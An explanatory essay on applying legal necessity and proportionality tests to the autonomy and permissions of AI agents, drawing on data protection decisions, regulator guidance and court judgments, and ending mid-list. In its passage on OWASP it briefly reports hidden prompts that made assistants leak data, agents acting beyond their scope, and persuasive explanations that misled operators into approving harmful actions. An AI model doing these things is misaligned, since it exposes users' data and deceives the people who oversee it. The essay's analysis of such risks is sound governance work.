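# Necessity and proportionality tests as a gate on deploying autonomous AI agents

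## What does a necessity and proportionality test ask?

A proportionality test is a procedure for deciding whether someone with power over other people may use a measure that burdens their rights or interests. Judges apply it to statutes and police orders, and data protection authorities apply much the same reasoning to cameras, scanners and software. A measure must pass all four steps of the test: it must pursue a legitimate aim; it must advance that aim (suitability); there must be no less intrusive means that would achieve the aim as well (necessity); and the gain must justify the burden (balancing). *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) reports that nearly every working system of constitutional review had adopted the main elements of the test by the end of the 1990s, with the United States as a partial exception.

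### The four steps, tried on a fingerprint clock

Some employers who pay by the hour record attendance with clocks that recognise a finger or a face, because staff can sign a paper sheet for a colleague or lend out a swipe card. Two regulators ruled on such clocks in 2024. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 114/2024* (2024) concerned a company that had made about 200 workers clock in by fingerprint. In its *Enforcement Notice* (2024), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled against Serco Leisure, which scanned the faces of staff at 38 leisure centres and also took fingerprints at two of them. Both decisions contain material for most of the test's four steps, although neither authority set out its reasoning in that form.

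The first step is to identify the aim and check that it is legitimate. Paying people for the hours they worked is clearly legitimate, and so is stopping fraud. The difficulty is usually in defining the aim precisely, which matters because every later step refers back to it. The Belgian company gave inspectors four aims: payroll records, fraud prevention, safety, and control of access to the building. Its own register of data processing listed one of these, and its brochure for new workers listed two. Canadian courts require a specific aim, and it must be the real one the legislature had when it adopted the measure. *Section 1*, Department of Justice Canada's summary of the case law, explains that the aim also cannot simply describe the means. An employer whose declared aim was "to identify staff by their fingerprints" would have no alternatives left to consider.

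Suitability is usually easy to show. The Supreme Court of Canada has called its version of the test "not particularly onerous", and a government there need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may help. But the same device can suit one aim and do little for another. A fingerprint clock easily passes if the aim is to stop fraud, because workers can't easily clock in for each other. The Belgian inspectors were not persuaded that it served the safety aim. The company wanted to be sure that someone was always checking the machines, but a worker who is on site is not necessarily at a machine, and staff did not have to clock out for breaks. The inspectors added that in a fire, the number of people in the building matters more than who they are.

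Stone Sweet and Mathews write that necessity "has more bite". Here the judge looks for a less intrusive means, one that burdens people less. The Belgian Data Protection Authority pointed to ordinary time clocks, staff cards and access codes, with spot checks at the entrance if needed. The company had made its purchase because of a single fraud, in which a worker left early and signed the paper register for the end of the day. The ICO listed cards, fobs and sign-in sheets, and added the option of disciplining the people who cheated.

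The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose work supplies much of the modern theory, describes this step in terms of Pareto optimality. Write E(m) for how far a measure m achieves the aim and B(m) for the burden it puts on people. Then m fails if some available alternative a has

E(a) ≥ E(m) and B(a) < B(m).

The alternative recovers at least as much pay and is less intrusive, so nobody has to decide how much recovered pay would justify taking a fingerprint. Courts disagree, however, about whether an alternative that works almost as well should count.

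Balancing requires weighing unlike things against each other, which the necessity step avoids. Suppose half the night shift had been using cards to clock in for the other half, and only biometrics would stop it. The biometric clock would then pass the first three steps, but a judge would still have to decide whether the wages saved justify the intrusion. The ICO counted several burdens: biometric data are unique to a person and can do more harm if they leak, the scans recur throughout a person's employment, and staff have little or no control over them. Workers' consent does little to offset these burdens. The Belgian company said its workers had consented and had found badges a nuisance, but the fingerprint clock was the only way to record hours there, and workers who broke the clocking rules risked sanctions.

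Alexy's rule for this last step is that the greater the harm to one interest, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He accepts that the rule does not set the weights, which is roughly what critics of balancing first object to. In Canada this step has rarely decided a case alone. The Department of Justice Canada knows of one Supreme Court judgment, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which a measure passed every other step and failed this one. Both staff clocks failed on necessity, and the ICO also faulted Serco's balancing.

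### From Prussian police law to the GDPR

The idea began as a limit on police power in eighteenth-century Germany, when "police" covered nearly everything the state did inside its borders. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace it to jurists such as Günther Heinrich von Berg, who held that the police power may go no further than its goals require, and Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who held that the state could demand a private sacrifice only for a clearly weightier public good. After its Kreuzberg judgment of 1882, the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court examined whether police measures went further than their objective required. The jurist Fritz Fleiner summarized the principle by saying that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons, a phrase German lawyers still repeat.

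The German Federal Constitutional Court brought the test into constitutional law in the 1950s. Its best-known early case concerned a Bavarian rule that allowed a new pharmacy only where there were few enough pharmacies per inhabitant. The judges suspected that the rule existed to shield established pharmacists from competition, but they struck it down because less restrictive alternatives were available, without ruling on that suspicion. Since the Prussian cases, one use of the test has been to let courts reject a rule with a suspect motive even when nobody can prove that motive.

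Canada's version dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A statute presumed that anyone caught with a narcotic intended to traffic in it, and the accused argued that this violated the presumption of innocence. The court struck the provision down and set out the sequence that Canadian judges have followed since: a pressing and substantial objective, a rational connection between the measure and that objective, minimal impairment of the right, and a final weighing of good effects against bad. These steps correspond to those of the German test, though the vocabulary differs.

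In Europe, the test now comes mainly from two texts. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on rights only if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, genuinely meet an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others, and are necessary and proportionate. Articles 8 to 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which cover private life, religion, expression and assembly, allow restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to require a pressing social need, and it treats "necessary" as stronger than desirable but weaker than indispensable.

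Both texts address public authorities. Private employers face the necessity question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection statute, of which Britain keeps its own version. The GDPR allows most uses of personal data only where they are "necessary" for something, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. Through this requirement, a test once used to restrain Prussian police officers came to apply to a leisure centre's use of a time clock.

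### Who has to prove it, and how strictly

In a Canadian court, the person challenging a measure must first show that it limits a right. Whoever wants to justify the limit, usually the government, must then prove on the balance of probabilities that it is justified. Judges generally expect cogent evidence, including social science where it exists. If the research is inconclusive or impossible to produce, reason and logic may be enough. The government should also present evidence of why it did not choose less intrusive measures that would have been equally effective.

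The Serco case shows the effect of putting the burden on that side. Serco was a controller, which in data protection law means the body that decides why and how to process personal data. It told the ICO that biometrics was "the sole technology capable of eliminating buddy punching", meaning clocking in for an absent colleague. It gave no figures for how many people had done this and accepted that they were a minority. Serco had to show why cards were not good enough, and it failed to do so, without the regulator having to prove that cards would work at the leisure centres. When nobody knows whether the milder option would have worked, the party with the burden of proof loses, so who carries it can settle the case.

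The timing of Serco's justification also counted against it. Serco had completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. But it assessed its legitimate interests only after the scanners were in use and the regulator had contacted it, and it named the employment statutes it relied on only when it answered the preliminary notice. The Belgian company could not produce any internal document showing that anyone had considered alternatives. A justification put together afterwards is weak evidence that an organisation compared the alternatives while it was still free to choose between them.

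Courts review some measures more strictly than others. When EU institutions make complex economic or technical choices, the EU's Court of Justice often asks only whether the measure was manifestly inappropriate. For limits on privacy and data protection, the same court accepts only what is "strictly necessary". *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right (2017)*, a toolkit for lawmakers from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy authority, concludes that the legislature therefore has less room to choose its means and that courts review the choice more closely, taking account of how serious the interference is. Likewise, Canadian judges might not ask for social science evidence where the infringement is minimal.

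This makes a fingerprint clock harder for an employer to justify than a swipe card. The GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies. The Belgian Data Protection Authority thought that biometrics might be justified for entry to areas with particular safety concerns, such as those where staff handle food or dangerous substances, but it saw no such concern with a time clock. A more serious intrusion therefore needs better evidence to justify it, and it also weighs more heavily in the balancing that follows.

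American courts use three levels of review. Under the most demanding, strict scrutiny, the government must show that its measure serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored, and is the least restrictive means available. This resembles the first three steps of proportionality but has no separate fourth step, so a law that passes the tailoring test generally stands, however heavily it burdens the right. Mathews and Stone Sweet argue in *All Things in Proportion* that all three levels have at times contained core elements of proportionality, and that the Supreme Court should develop its own version.

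### Why necessity comes before balancing

The EDPS advises lawmakers to stop if a measure fails on necessity, and not to propose it until they have changed it. Anyone who went straight to balancing could credit a measure with a benefit that was available without it. Suppose the fingerprint clock saves the company €100,000 a year in false claims. If cards and spot checks would save the same amount, the saving does not justify taking fingerprints, and the extra burden on staff brings no added benefit. The Court of Justice has also worked in this order. In several data protection cases, it found that a limit was not strictly necessary and did not go on to weigh it.

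In practice, the necessity and proportionality steps can overlap. Whether a surveillance power should cover all crimes or only serious ones can come up under either step, and the EDPS accepts that assessors may sometimes take the two together or in reverse order. A measure that turns out disproportionate may still pass if it is changed, and a quick guide from the EDPS (2020) suggests safeguards such as a narrower set of data, an expiry date or specific oversight.

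The EDPS uses "proportionality test" for the last step alone, which it later covered separately in its *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019). Constitutional lawyers mostly use the term for the whole sequence. From here on, "proportionality test" means all four steps, "necessity" means the third, and "balancing" means the fourth, which lawyers also call proportionality in the strict sense.

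### From the clock to the agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through software tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Suppose the employer with the time clock buys one for its payroll office. The agent reads the clock records, writes to staff about gaps, works out what each person is owed and corrects the wages. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and chooses its settings. It is also a controller, because the agent handles personal data for the employer's purposes, and it may well have to carry out a DPIA.

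Two of those settings, permissions and autonomy, are easy to confuse. Permissions are the data, tools and actions that the agent can reach. For example, it might have access to the clock records but not the sickness files, or to the live wage ledger rather than only a copy. Autonomy is how far the agent may decide and act without a person's approval. With the same access to the ledger, one agent might need a payroll clerk's approval before every change, another only before deductions above £50, and a third not at all.

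An employer that picks the third arrangement is in much the same position as Serco with its scanners. It has an aim, believes the arrangement serves it, and has passed over alternatives that would have left staff less exposed to a wrong deduction. In the clock cases, the regulators stepped in after the devices had been in use for years. A gate would come earlier. The deployer would need approval before the agent starts work, and someone could refuse it. Can the same four steps, applied at that point, decide how much autonomy an agent gets?

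## What would the test examine when the measure is an AI agent's autonomy?

In the clock cases, the regulators judged a single device, but a payroll agent has many permissions and approval settings that the employer can change independently. It therefore makes sense to test each added permission or increase in autonomy, first by comparing the agent with and without it.

Testing the agent as a whole would credit the last grant of autonomy with gains that came from earlier ones. Suppose a payroll office spends 60 hours a month correcting wages by hand. An agent that drafts the corrections for a clerk to approve cuts this to 12 hours, and an agent that makes them alone cuts it to 4. The unsupervised agent saves 56 hours compared with correcting wages by hand, but only the 8 hours saved by removing the approval step count in favour of letting it dock someone's pay without review.

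### The terms, one by one

The rest of the vocabulary carries over from the clock with few changes.

| Term | Fingerprint clock | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Identifying staff by fingerprint | Letting the agent change wages without a clerk's approval |
| Legitimate aim | Paying people for the hours they worked | Correct wages by payday, at a lower cost |
| Suitability | Does the clock stop false entries? | Are wages more accurate, earlier or cheaper if no clerk approves the changes? |
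| Less intrusive means | Cards, codes, spot checks | The same agent with an approval step or fewer permissions, a fixed payroll program, a clerk |
| Equal effectiveness | As little false clocking | As many correct wages by the same payday, at a similar cost |
| Burden | Taking and storing biometric data | Wrong deductions that nobody reviews, and more reading of personal records |
| Balancing | Wages saved against the intrusion | Hours saved against the added harm to staff |

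Defining the aim needs the most care. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself". "To automate payroll" is therefore no better an aim than "to identify staff by their fingerprints" was for the clock, because both describe a means. Saving clerks' time is a legitimate aim, and requiring approvals will nearly always save a little less of it, because approvals take time. But if that is the aim, the time saved is the only benefit the employer can count when assessing proportionality.

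The alternatives also include using no agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that deterministic workflows, which follow a fixed sequence of steps, may suit some uses better than agents. A program that applies the pay rules in a set order might handle most gaps in the clock records.

A less autonomous agent usually burdens people less, but not always. An approval step can let a clerk see a colleague's pay record, perhaps including a note about sick leave. The AEPD says an agent could improve privacy by handling necessary sensitive data without exposing it to human operators. The deployer has to check that the less autonomous alternative is less intrusive, rather than assume so because a human is involved.

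### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. In the payroll office, these would look roughly as follows:

1. **Operator.** The clerk runs the payroll, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The clerk and the agent agree a plan and divide the work, and the clerk can take over any part of it.
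3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the clerk for advice, for example on how to treat a disputed shift. The clerk can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the clerk only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or reaches a consequential action that requires sign-off.
5. **Observer.** The clerk can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

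These levels are too coarse to be the only unit of comparison. A clerk is an approver whether the agent needs approval for every wage change or only for deductions above £50, but the two arrangements expose staff to different risks.

The more useful claim for the necessity step is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action. A less intrusive means counts only if it is available. Reducing an agent's autonomy often requires only a change of settings, whereas Serco would have had to replace its scanners. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, notes that many agents under development let the deployer choose which actions to authorise, such as purchases up to a certain sum. Agents from outside suppliers may offer less choice, and IMDA warns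 that deployers can find them hard to observe and control. A deployer that bought an agent without an approval setting might argue that it had no alternative, even though it chose the product.

Permissions vary separately from autonomy. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for what an agent's tools enable it to do, and give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It has little agency and a lot of autonomy. IMDA calls the range of possible actions the "action-space" and describes four versions of a software engineering agent:

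| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files, needs approval to read one, cannot change any | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults, cannot change any | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and puts it into use on its own |

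A deployer who starts with an agent that can do everything alone can normally make it less intrusive by reducing either its permissions or its autonomy. It is harder to compare an agent that reads every file unsupervised with one that changes files under approval, because the first sees more without asking and the second can do more damage. Alexy's formula for necessity doesn't settle which is less intrusive until someone decides which burden is greater, and the necessity step was supposed to avoid that kind of weighing. Deployers can mostly avoid it by changing one setting at a time.

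Feng and colleagues also propose assisted evaluation, a way to measure how much user involvement an agent needs. The evaluator sets a pass mark T and first runs the agent alone. If the agent falls short, the evaluator adds user involvement round by round, beginning with approvals and then advice, until it reaches T. An agent that reaches T unaided counts as level 5.

A necessity review would run the same trials in the opposite order. It would begin with the clerk in charge and grant more autonomy only if the lower level failed to achieve the employer's aim. Suppose an agent gets 99% of wages right at every level. Assisted evaluation would place it at level 5. A necessity review would leave it at level 1 if accuracy were the employer's only aim, or choose a level in between if the employer also wanted to save clerks' time. Either way, the evaluator needs results at each level. The essay's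 proposed "autonomy certificates" have a similar limitation. A third party would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting, but the developer would have to prove only that the agent stays within that level, not that anyone needs that much autonomy.

### Whose interests are at stake

Feng and colleagues' scale describes the user's role, but the user is often not the person an error would harm. At level 4, the payroll clerk has a say before the agent makes a deduction, but not the night-shift worker who loses the money.

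The people the agent acts on have the most obvious interest. IMDA lists erroneous, unauthorised and unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems as risks. For the night-shift worker, these could include a wrong deduction, or an agent that queries the hours of some groups of staff more than others. Employees who work with the agent also have interests, because its logs and memory record what they do. The AEPD warns that this information can amount to a profile of them.

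The test would also examine the effect on people who have nothing to do with the task. An agent that searches emails to explain a missing clock entry may read about a worker's sick child. In an example from the AEPD, an agent checking whether one employee is on the guest list for an event could download the list and process everybody's data, or ask the organiser about that one person. In October 2026 the AEPD also published ten recommendations for individuals who use agents. Hennis (2026) reports in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that the AEPD used one of them to warn users that their own authorisation does not extend to other people's data in their contacts, chats and files.

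Some of these burdens are certain and others are only possible. The AEPD uses the term "critical impact" for an effect on people's rights that is sure to happen, such as the recording of all of someone's communications, and tells controllers to analyse whether such impacts are proportionate. WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* summarises a scenario in which agents reduce privacy while working as intended, simply by accessing large amounts of personal data. The burden B of a measure m can therefore be split into two parts:

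B(m) = C(m) + Σ pᵢ(m) × hᵢ(m)

Here C is the certain intrusion, pᵢ is the probability of a particular harm, and hᵢ is its severity. The sum is only a sorting aid, because lost wages and lost privacy have no common unit. IMDA's risk factors still fit it fairly well. IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that affect probability, and access to sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and their reversibility among those that affect severity.

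An approval step before each wage change reduces p, because the clerk can catch a wrong deduction, but it doesn't change C, because the agent has already read the sickness file by the time it requests approval. Adding an approver is therefore the wrong alternative for an employer responding to a complaint about snooping. The employer should remove the agent's access to the file or, as the ICO suggests for personal information, make the agent ask before opening it.

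### Least privilege, least agency and the UNESCO principle

The principle of least privilege, which security engineers already use, resembles a necessity test because it gives a person or program only the access its task requires. The AEPD calls it the basic principle for managing agents' access. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant, which may not need broad web search if it already has the latest software documentation.

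OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, extended the idea from permissions to autonomy in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* of December 2025. More than 100 experts and practitioners worked on the list, according to OWASP (2025). It introduced the principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. OWASP wrote the list in response to actual incidents. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), mentions hidden prompts that made assistants leak data and stolen credentials that let agents operate far outside their intended scope. It also mentions polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions, so an approval step can itself be a point of attack.

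Least agency is close to the necessity step, but it limits an agent's autonomy only relative to the task it has been assigned. An agent whose task is to "run payroll" needs access to nearly everything in the payroll system, and the principle gives no reason to ask whether the task should have been narrower. It also has no balancing step, so an agent could have exactly the autonomy its task requires and still impose a greater burden on staff than the task justifies. And because OWASP is concerned with security, the principle does little to limit intrusion that is certain to occur even when the agent works perfectly.

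UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, comes closer to the full test. Under its principle of "proportionality and do no harm", nothing in the life cycle of an AI system should go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Whoever uses AI should be able to justify the decision to use it and the choice of method. The method must be proportionate to the aim, respect human rights, suit the context and have a sound scientific basis. When a decision is hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, a human should have the final say. An agent's degree of autonomy can reasonably count as part of the method, although the principle does not specifically mention it. The Recommendation is not binding and does not set out how to compare one method with a less intrusive one.

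### What regulators asked of deployers in 2026

The Spanish, British, Singaporean and Dutch authorities published documents on AI agents in the first half of 2026, but only the Spanish authority, the AEPD, clearly asks controllers to justify the autonomy itself. It says a controller must set the degree of autonomy separately for each processing activity, based on its context, scope and purposes, the risk to people, and the rules on automated decisions. The choice must be "properly justified, evidence-based, and documented". Our employer might let its agent answer questions about holiday entitlement on its own but give it very little autonomy over wages.

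Even this falls short of a necessity step, because the AEPD does not tell controllers to compare the chosen agent with a less autonomous one. A controller could therefore document that its setting is safe without showing that it needs that much autonomy. Much of the surrounding advice is about limiting risk through approval before irreversible actions, controls that tighten as the impact grows, and a "Rule of 2" against dangerous combinations of access and action. The AEPD's October recommendations for individuals are also about limiting risk. Hennis reports that they include read-only access where possible and confirmation before the agent sends, shares, deletes or pays.

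The ICO says organisations need to justify an agent's permission to access and use personal information, and the chance that the data might be useful later is not enough. It says less about autonomy. It notes that deployers lack full control over how agents behave, but still control whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. It may say more later, as the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents in its response to the government on AI innovation. Its statutory code on AI and automated decisions was still in preparation in August, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026).

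IMDA's framework, last updated in June 2026, is mainly about risk. Under it, deployers should weigh the risks of a use against its benefits, keep permissions to a minimum, bind the agent to standard procedures, and require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. They then decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. An agent with more autonomy than it needs can pass this test if the remaining risk is small.

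In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a company that automates business software, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent now handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. None of the three scores measures what the extra autonomy gains, though the scheme looks sensible and probably gives the same answer as a proportionality test for most tickets. To test the first group for necessity, Dayos would also need to know how much slower or more expensive password resets would be if an engineer had to approve them.

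On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar systems on security grounds. According to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* (2026), users give OpenClaw full access to their computer, including email and files, and the authority cited the risk of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access. These risks are reasons to avoid an unsafe product, whether or not its users have a good reason to want that much autonomy.

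I think this pattern arises mainly because data protection law asks for the processing of data to be necessary. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that replaces the employee who books its travel with an in-house agent. If the agent consults the same services as the employee did, the processing is the same and the organisation needs no new legal basis for it. By that reasoning, our employer could hand a clerk's job to an unsupervised agent without reassessing whether the processing is necessary. It would still have to reassess the risks, and the rules on automated decisions might apply. A regulator that wants deployers to show why an agent should act alone has to require that separately.

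### Private deployers

A natural objection is that the doctrine was built to restrain states. A state can compel people, so it owes them reasons. A company is normally free to choose its own tools, its customers can go elsewhere, and the EU Charter protects its freedom to conduct a business. On this view, a shop that lets an agent refuse refunds without review may be making a mistake, but it does not have to prove to anyone that this is necessary.

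European law has rejected the broad version of this objection. Serco and the Belgian company were private employers. A company that relies on its legitimate interests to process data must identify those interests clearly, show that the processing is necessary for them, and check that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override them. These requirements cover three of the test's four steps, and they largely imply the fourth, because an agent that advances no aim would hardly count as necessary. UNESCO addresses its Recommendation to private actors as well as states. Not everyone can go elsewhere, either. A worker cannot choose a different payroll system without changing jobs, and the people mentioned in a worker's emails never dealt with the employer.

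A narrower version of the objection is correct. If an agent reorders a company's own stock and only the company is likely to lose from an error, there is no burden on others for the test to examine. The AEPD's guidelines likewise leave out agents that process no personal data. The first step also constrains companies less than governments, because saving money is a legitimate aim for a business, so the result depends more on balancing. A public measure often benefits the people it burdens, at least as members of the public, whereas the night-shift worker may gain nothing from a cheaper payroll office. If anything, that seems to be a reason to require more of the employer.

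### Agents without a fixed purpose

A necessity test compares how well two options achieve an aim, so it is unclear what to compare when an agent's aim is open-ended. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that agents which pursue open-ended objectives and create their own workflows fundamentally challenge laws that depend on purpose limitation, the rule that organisations must collect data for specified purposes and keep to them. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will respond by setting purposes broad enough to cover anything an agent might do. If the payroll agent's purpose becomes "to help with staff matters", almost any permission would serve that purpose, and no narrower agent would serve it as well.

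Under a strict test, the deployer has to prove necessity, which it cannot do without naming a specific aim. This would keep many general-purpose agents away from personal data altogether and make them less useful. Some of the people the ICO consulted said that too little access to data and tools would significantly limit what agents can do, and others favoured giving agents a wide variety of information upfront because context helps them perform better.

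I think it is better to test kinds of action and leave the agent's overall goal as open as the deployer likes. The employer may not know what staff will ask next month, but it knows which tools it has connected. It can say why the agent should be able to open a sickness file, email a worker or change a wage, and whether the agent needs to do each alone. Dayos did something similar when it sorted its tickets by type. For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow rules instead of one with unrestricted access, and requiring human approval when an agent acts outside its usual scope. The deployer could relax these limits later. Some of the people the ICO consulted expected access to widen like this once an agent had shown that it worked.

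This answer works less well for agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser. Such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same machine, so the deployer has no list of tools to go through. The AEPD also notes that the same input can lead an agent to very different sequences of actions over time, which makes checks before deployment unreliable. If the burden of proof stays with the deployer, such an agent would have to start with approval steps, and the deployer would need evidence from supervised use before removing them.

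## How have courts applied the test to automated systems?

Six judgments from 2020 to 2026 show how courts apply the proportionality test to automated systems. None concerns an AI agent, and in all six a public authority ran the system. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a Welsh police force in a case about street cameras that recognise faces. High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld the London police's policy on similar cameras in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

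The other four judgments come from the rest of Europe. The District Court of The Hague ruled in 2020 on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, and the EU's Court of Justice dealt with airline passenger data in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). In 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police data analysis, and the European Court of Human Rights decided *Glukhin v Russia*, about a protester whom Moscow police had traced using facial recognition.

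| Case | System | What decided it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridges*, Court of Appeal (2020) | Live facial recognition in South Wales | Quality of the legal rule | Unlawful |
| SyRI, The Hague (2020) | Risk reports on possible benefit fraud | Balancing | Legislation set aside |
| *Ligue des droits humains*, EU Court of Justice (2022) | Automated screening of air passengers | Necessity | Upheld on a narrow reading, without self-learning systems |
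| German Constitutional Court (2023) | Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg | Balancing | Both laws unconstitutional |
| *Glukhin*, European Court of Human Rights (2023) | Facial recognition used on a lone protester | Mainly balancing | Rights violated |
| *Thompson and Carlo*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) | Live facial recognition in London | Quality of the legal rule | Lawful |

None of these courts rejected a system because a less intrusive means would have worked as well. The German court found that police data analysis passed the necessity step, the EU's Court of Justice used that step to narrow a system that it then allowed, and neither British court heard argument on it. Comparison with less intrusive means did decide other cases, such as the one about the Australian retailer Bunnings.

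### "In accordance with the law"

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires an authority that interferes with private life to show that it acted "in accordance with the law", and courts check this before they reach the four steps. The measure needs some basis in domestic law, and people must be able to find the rule, understand it and foresee roughly when the authority will use its power. The rule must also protect them from arbitrary decisions, which Holgate and Farbey, following an earlier House of Lords judgment, describe as decisions based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". The rule doesn't have to be a statute, and a police force's own policy can count, provided the force has published it.

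Unlike proportionality, this requirement is either met or not, and no benefit can justify a measure that lacks a proper legal basis. But how precise the law must be depends on what the authority is doing. In *Bridges*, the police argued that a more intrusive act needs a more precise law, the claimant agreed, and the Court of Appeal accepted the principle.

### Bridges: who and where

South Wales Police began trialling live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras on vans and poles filmed everyone in range, and software turned each face into a set of measurements and compared it with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether nearby colleagues should approach the person. The system immediately deleted the measurements of faces that didn't match. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 50 deployments, nearly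 all of them of people the police had no interest in. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him on a shopping street in Cardiff and again at a defence exhibition.

The Court of Appeal placed the system between ordinary police photography and the retention of fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new, and it automatically processed legally sensitive data about large numbers of uninvolved people. The court found that, for such a system, the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

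On the first point, the force's documents listed people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories, which are objective, but the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. On the second, the force cited only a statement that it had used the cameras at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. This described past use without limiting future use. The court suggested that a rule might, for example, require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there.

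When the High Court ruled for the police in 2019, it took into account that the force was still running a trial and might improve its policies. The Court of Appeal found this "a little curious", because an interference during such a trial also needs a legal basis.

The force's DPIA failed as a consequence. In it, the force recognised that Article 8 was relevant, explained how the system worked, and stated that it meant to process as many people as possible. But it assumed that using the cameras would be lawful. Because the rules left the two gaps over who and where, the DPIA could not have properly assessed the resulting risks or the measures needed to close the gaps. A deployer can therefore describe a system accurately and still fail if it has not settled what the system is allowed to do.

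Bridges lost on balancing, the last step of the test. Nobody disputed the aim or its connection to the measure, and his lawyers made no submissions on appeal about less intrusive means, so the judges went straight to balancing. They thought the scan had a negligible effect on him because it lasted an instant, no record was kept and no officer saw the result. He argued that they should also count the effect on everyone else who had walked past. The court answered that a burden of very little weight does not become heavier because others share it, and that balancing requires judgement rather than multiplication. The court did not need to settle any of this to decide the case, since the force had already lost on the legal rule.

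The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The court left it to the police to write better rules.

### Thompson and Carlo: a clear rule that covers most of London

In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He brought a claim in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police paid him a settlement and replaced its policy that September, and the case continued against the new policy. According to the judgment, the police had decided on a review in March, two months before the claim, but told the claimants only afterwards. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with the policy change.

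The new policy specifies where officers may use the cameras and who may go on a watchlist, which the South Wales documents left open. Officers may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for security at certain events and sites, or where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted or missing person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command. Most watchlist categories depend on a suspected offence, a court order or a warrant, and some must relate to the types of crime found at that hotspot.

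The claimants argued that this still let the police choose almost any busy place. Their expert, a professor of operational research, calculated that 52% of London, measured by its roads, lay within a crime hotspot and another 10% on the permitted access routes. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit his reports. They reasoned that the share of a city a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful, because the legal question is whether rules govern the choice. They also rejected the complaint that the policy let police rely on "operational experience" to identify hotspots. They read the phrase in context to mean the force's accumulated knowledge, applied to a specific criterion, rather than one officer's hunch.

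That reasoning is sound, but it shows how little the legality requirement can do alone. A rule that allows cameras at every hotspot in London leaves officers less room for arbitrary decisions than one that allows them "where appropriate", but it may still permit far more scanning than necessary. The judgment quotes a similar point from Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, that if the question is how much discretion is too much, a proportionality test is the only legal tool for answering it.

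The claimants did not ask the court to apply one. Their barrister confirmed that they raised no issue of justification or proportionality. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that they did not object to the cameras at major public events as such. They also left several other matters unargued or undeveloped:

- They did not challenge the choice of the top quarter as the cut-off for a hotspot. A cut-off at the top tenth would have allowed cameras in less of London.
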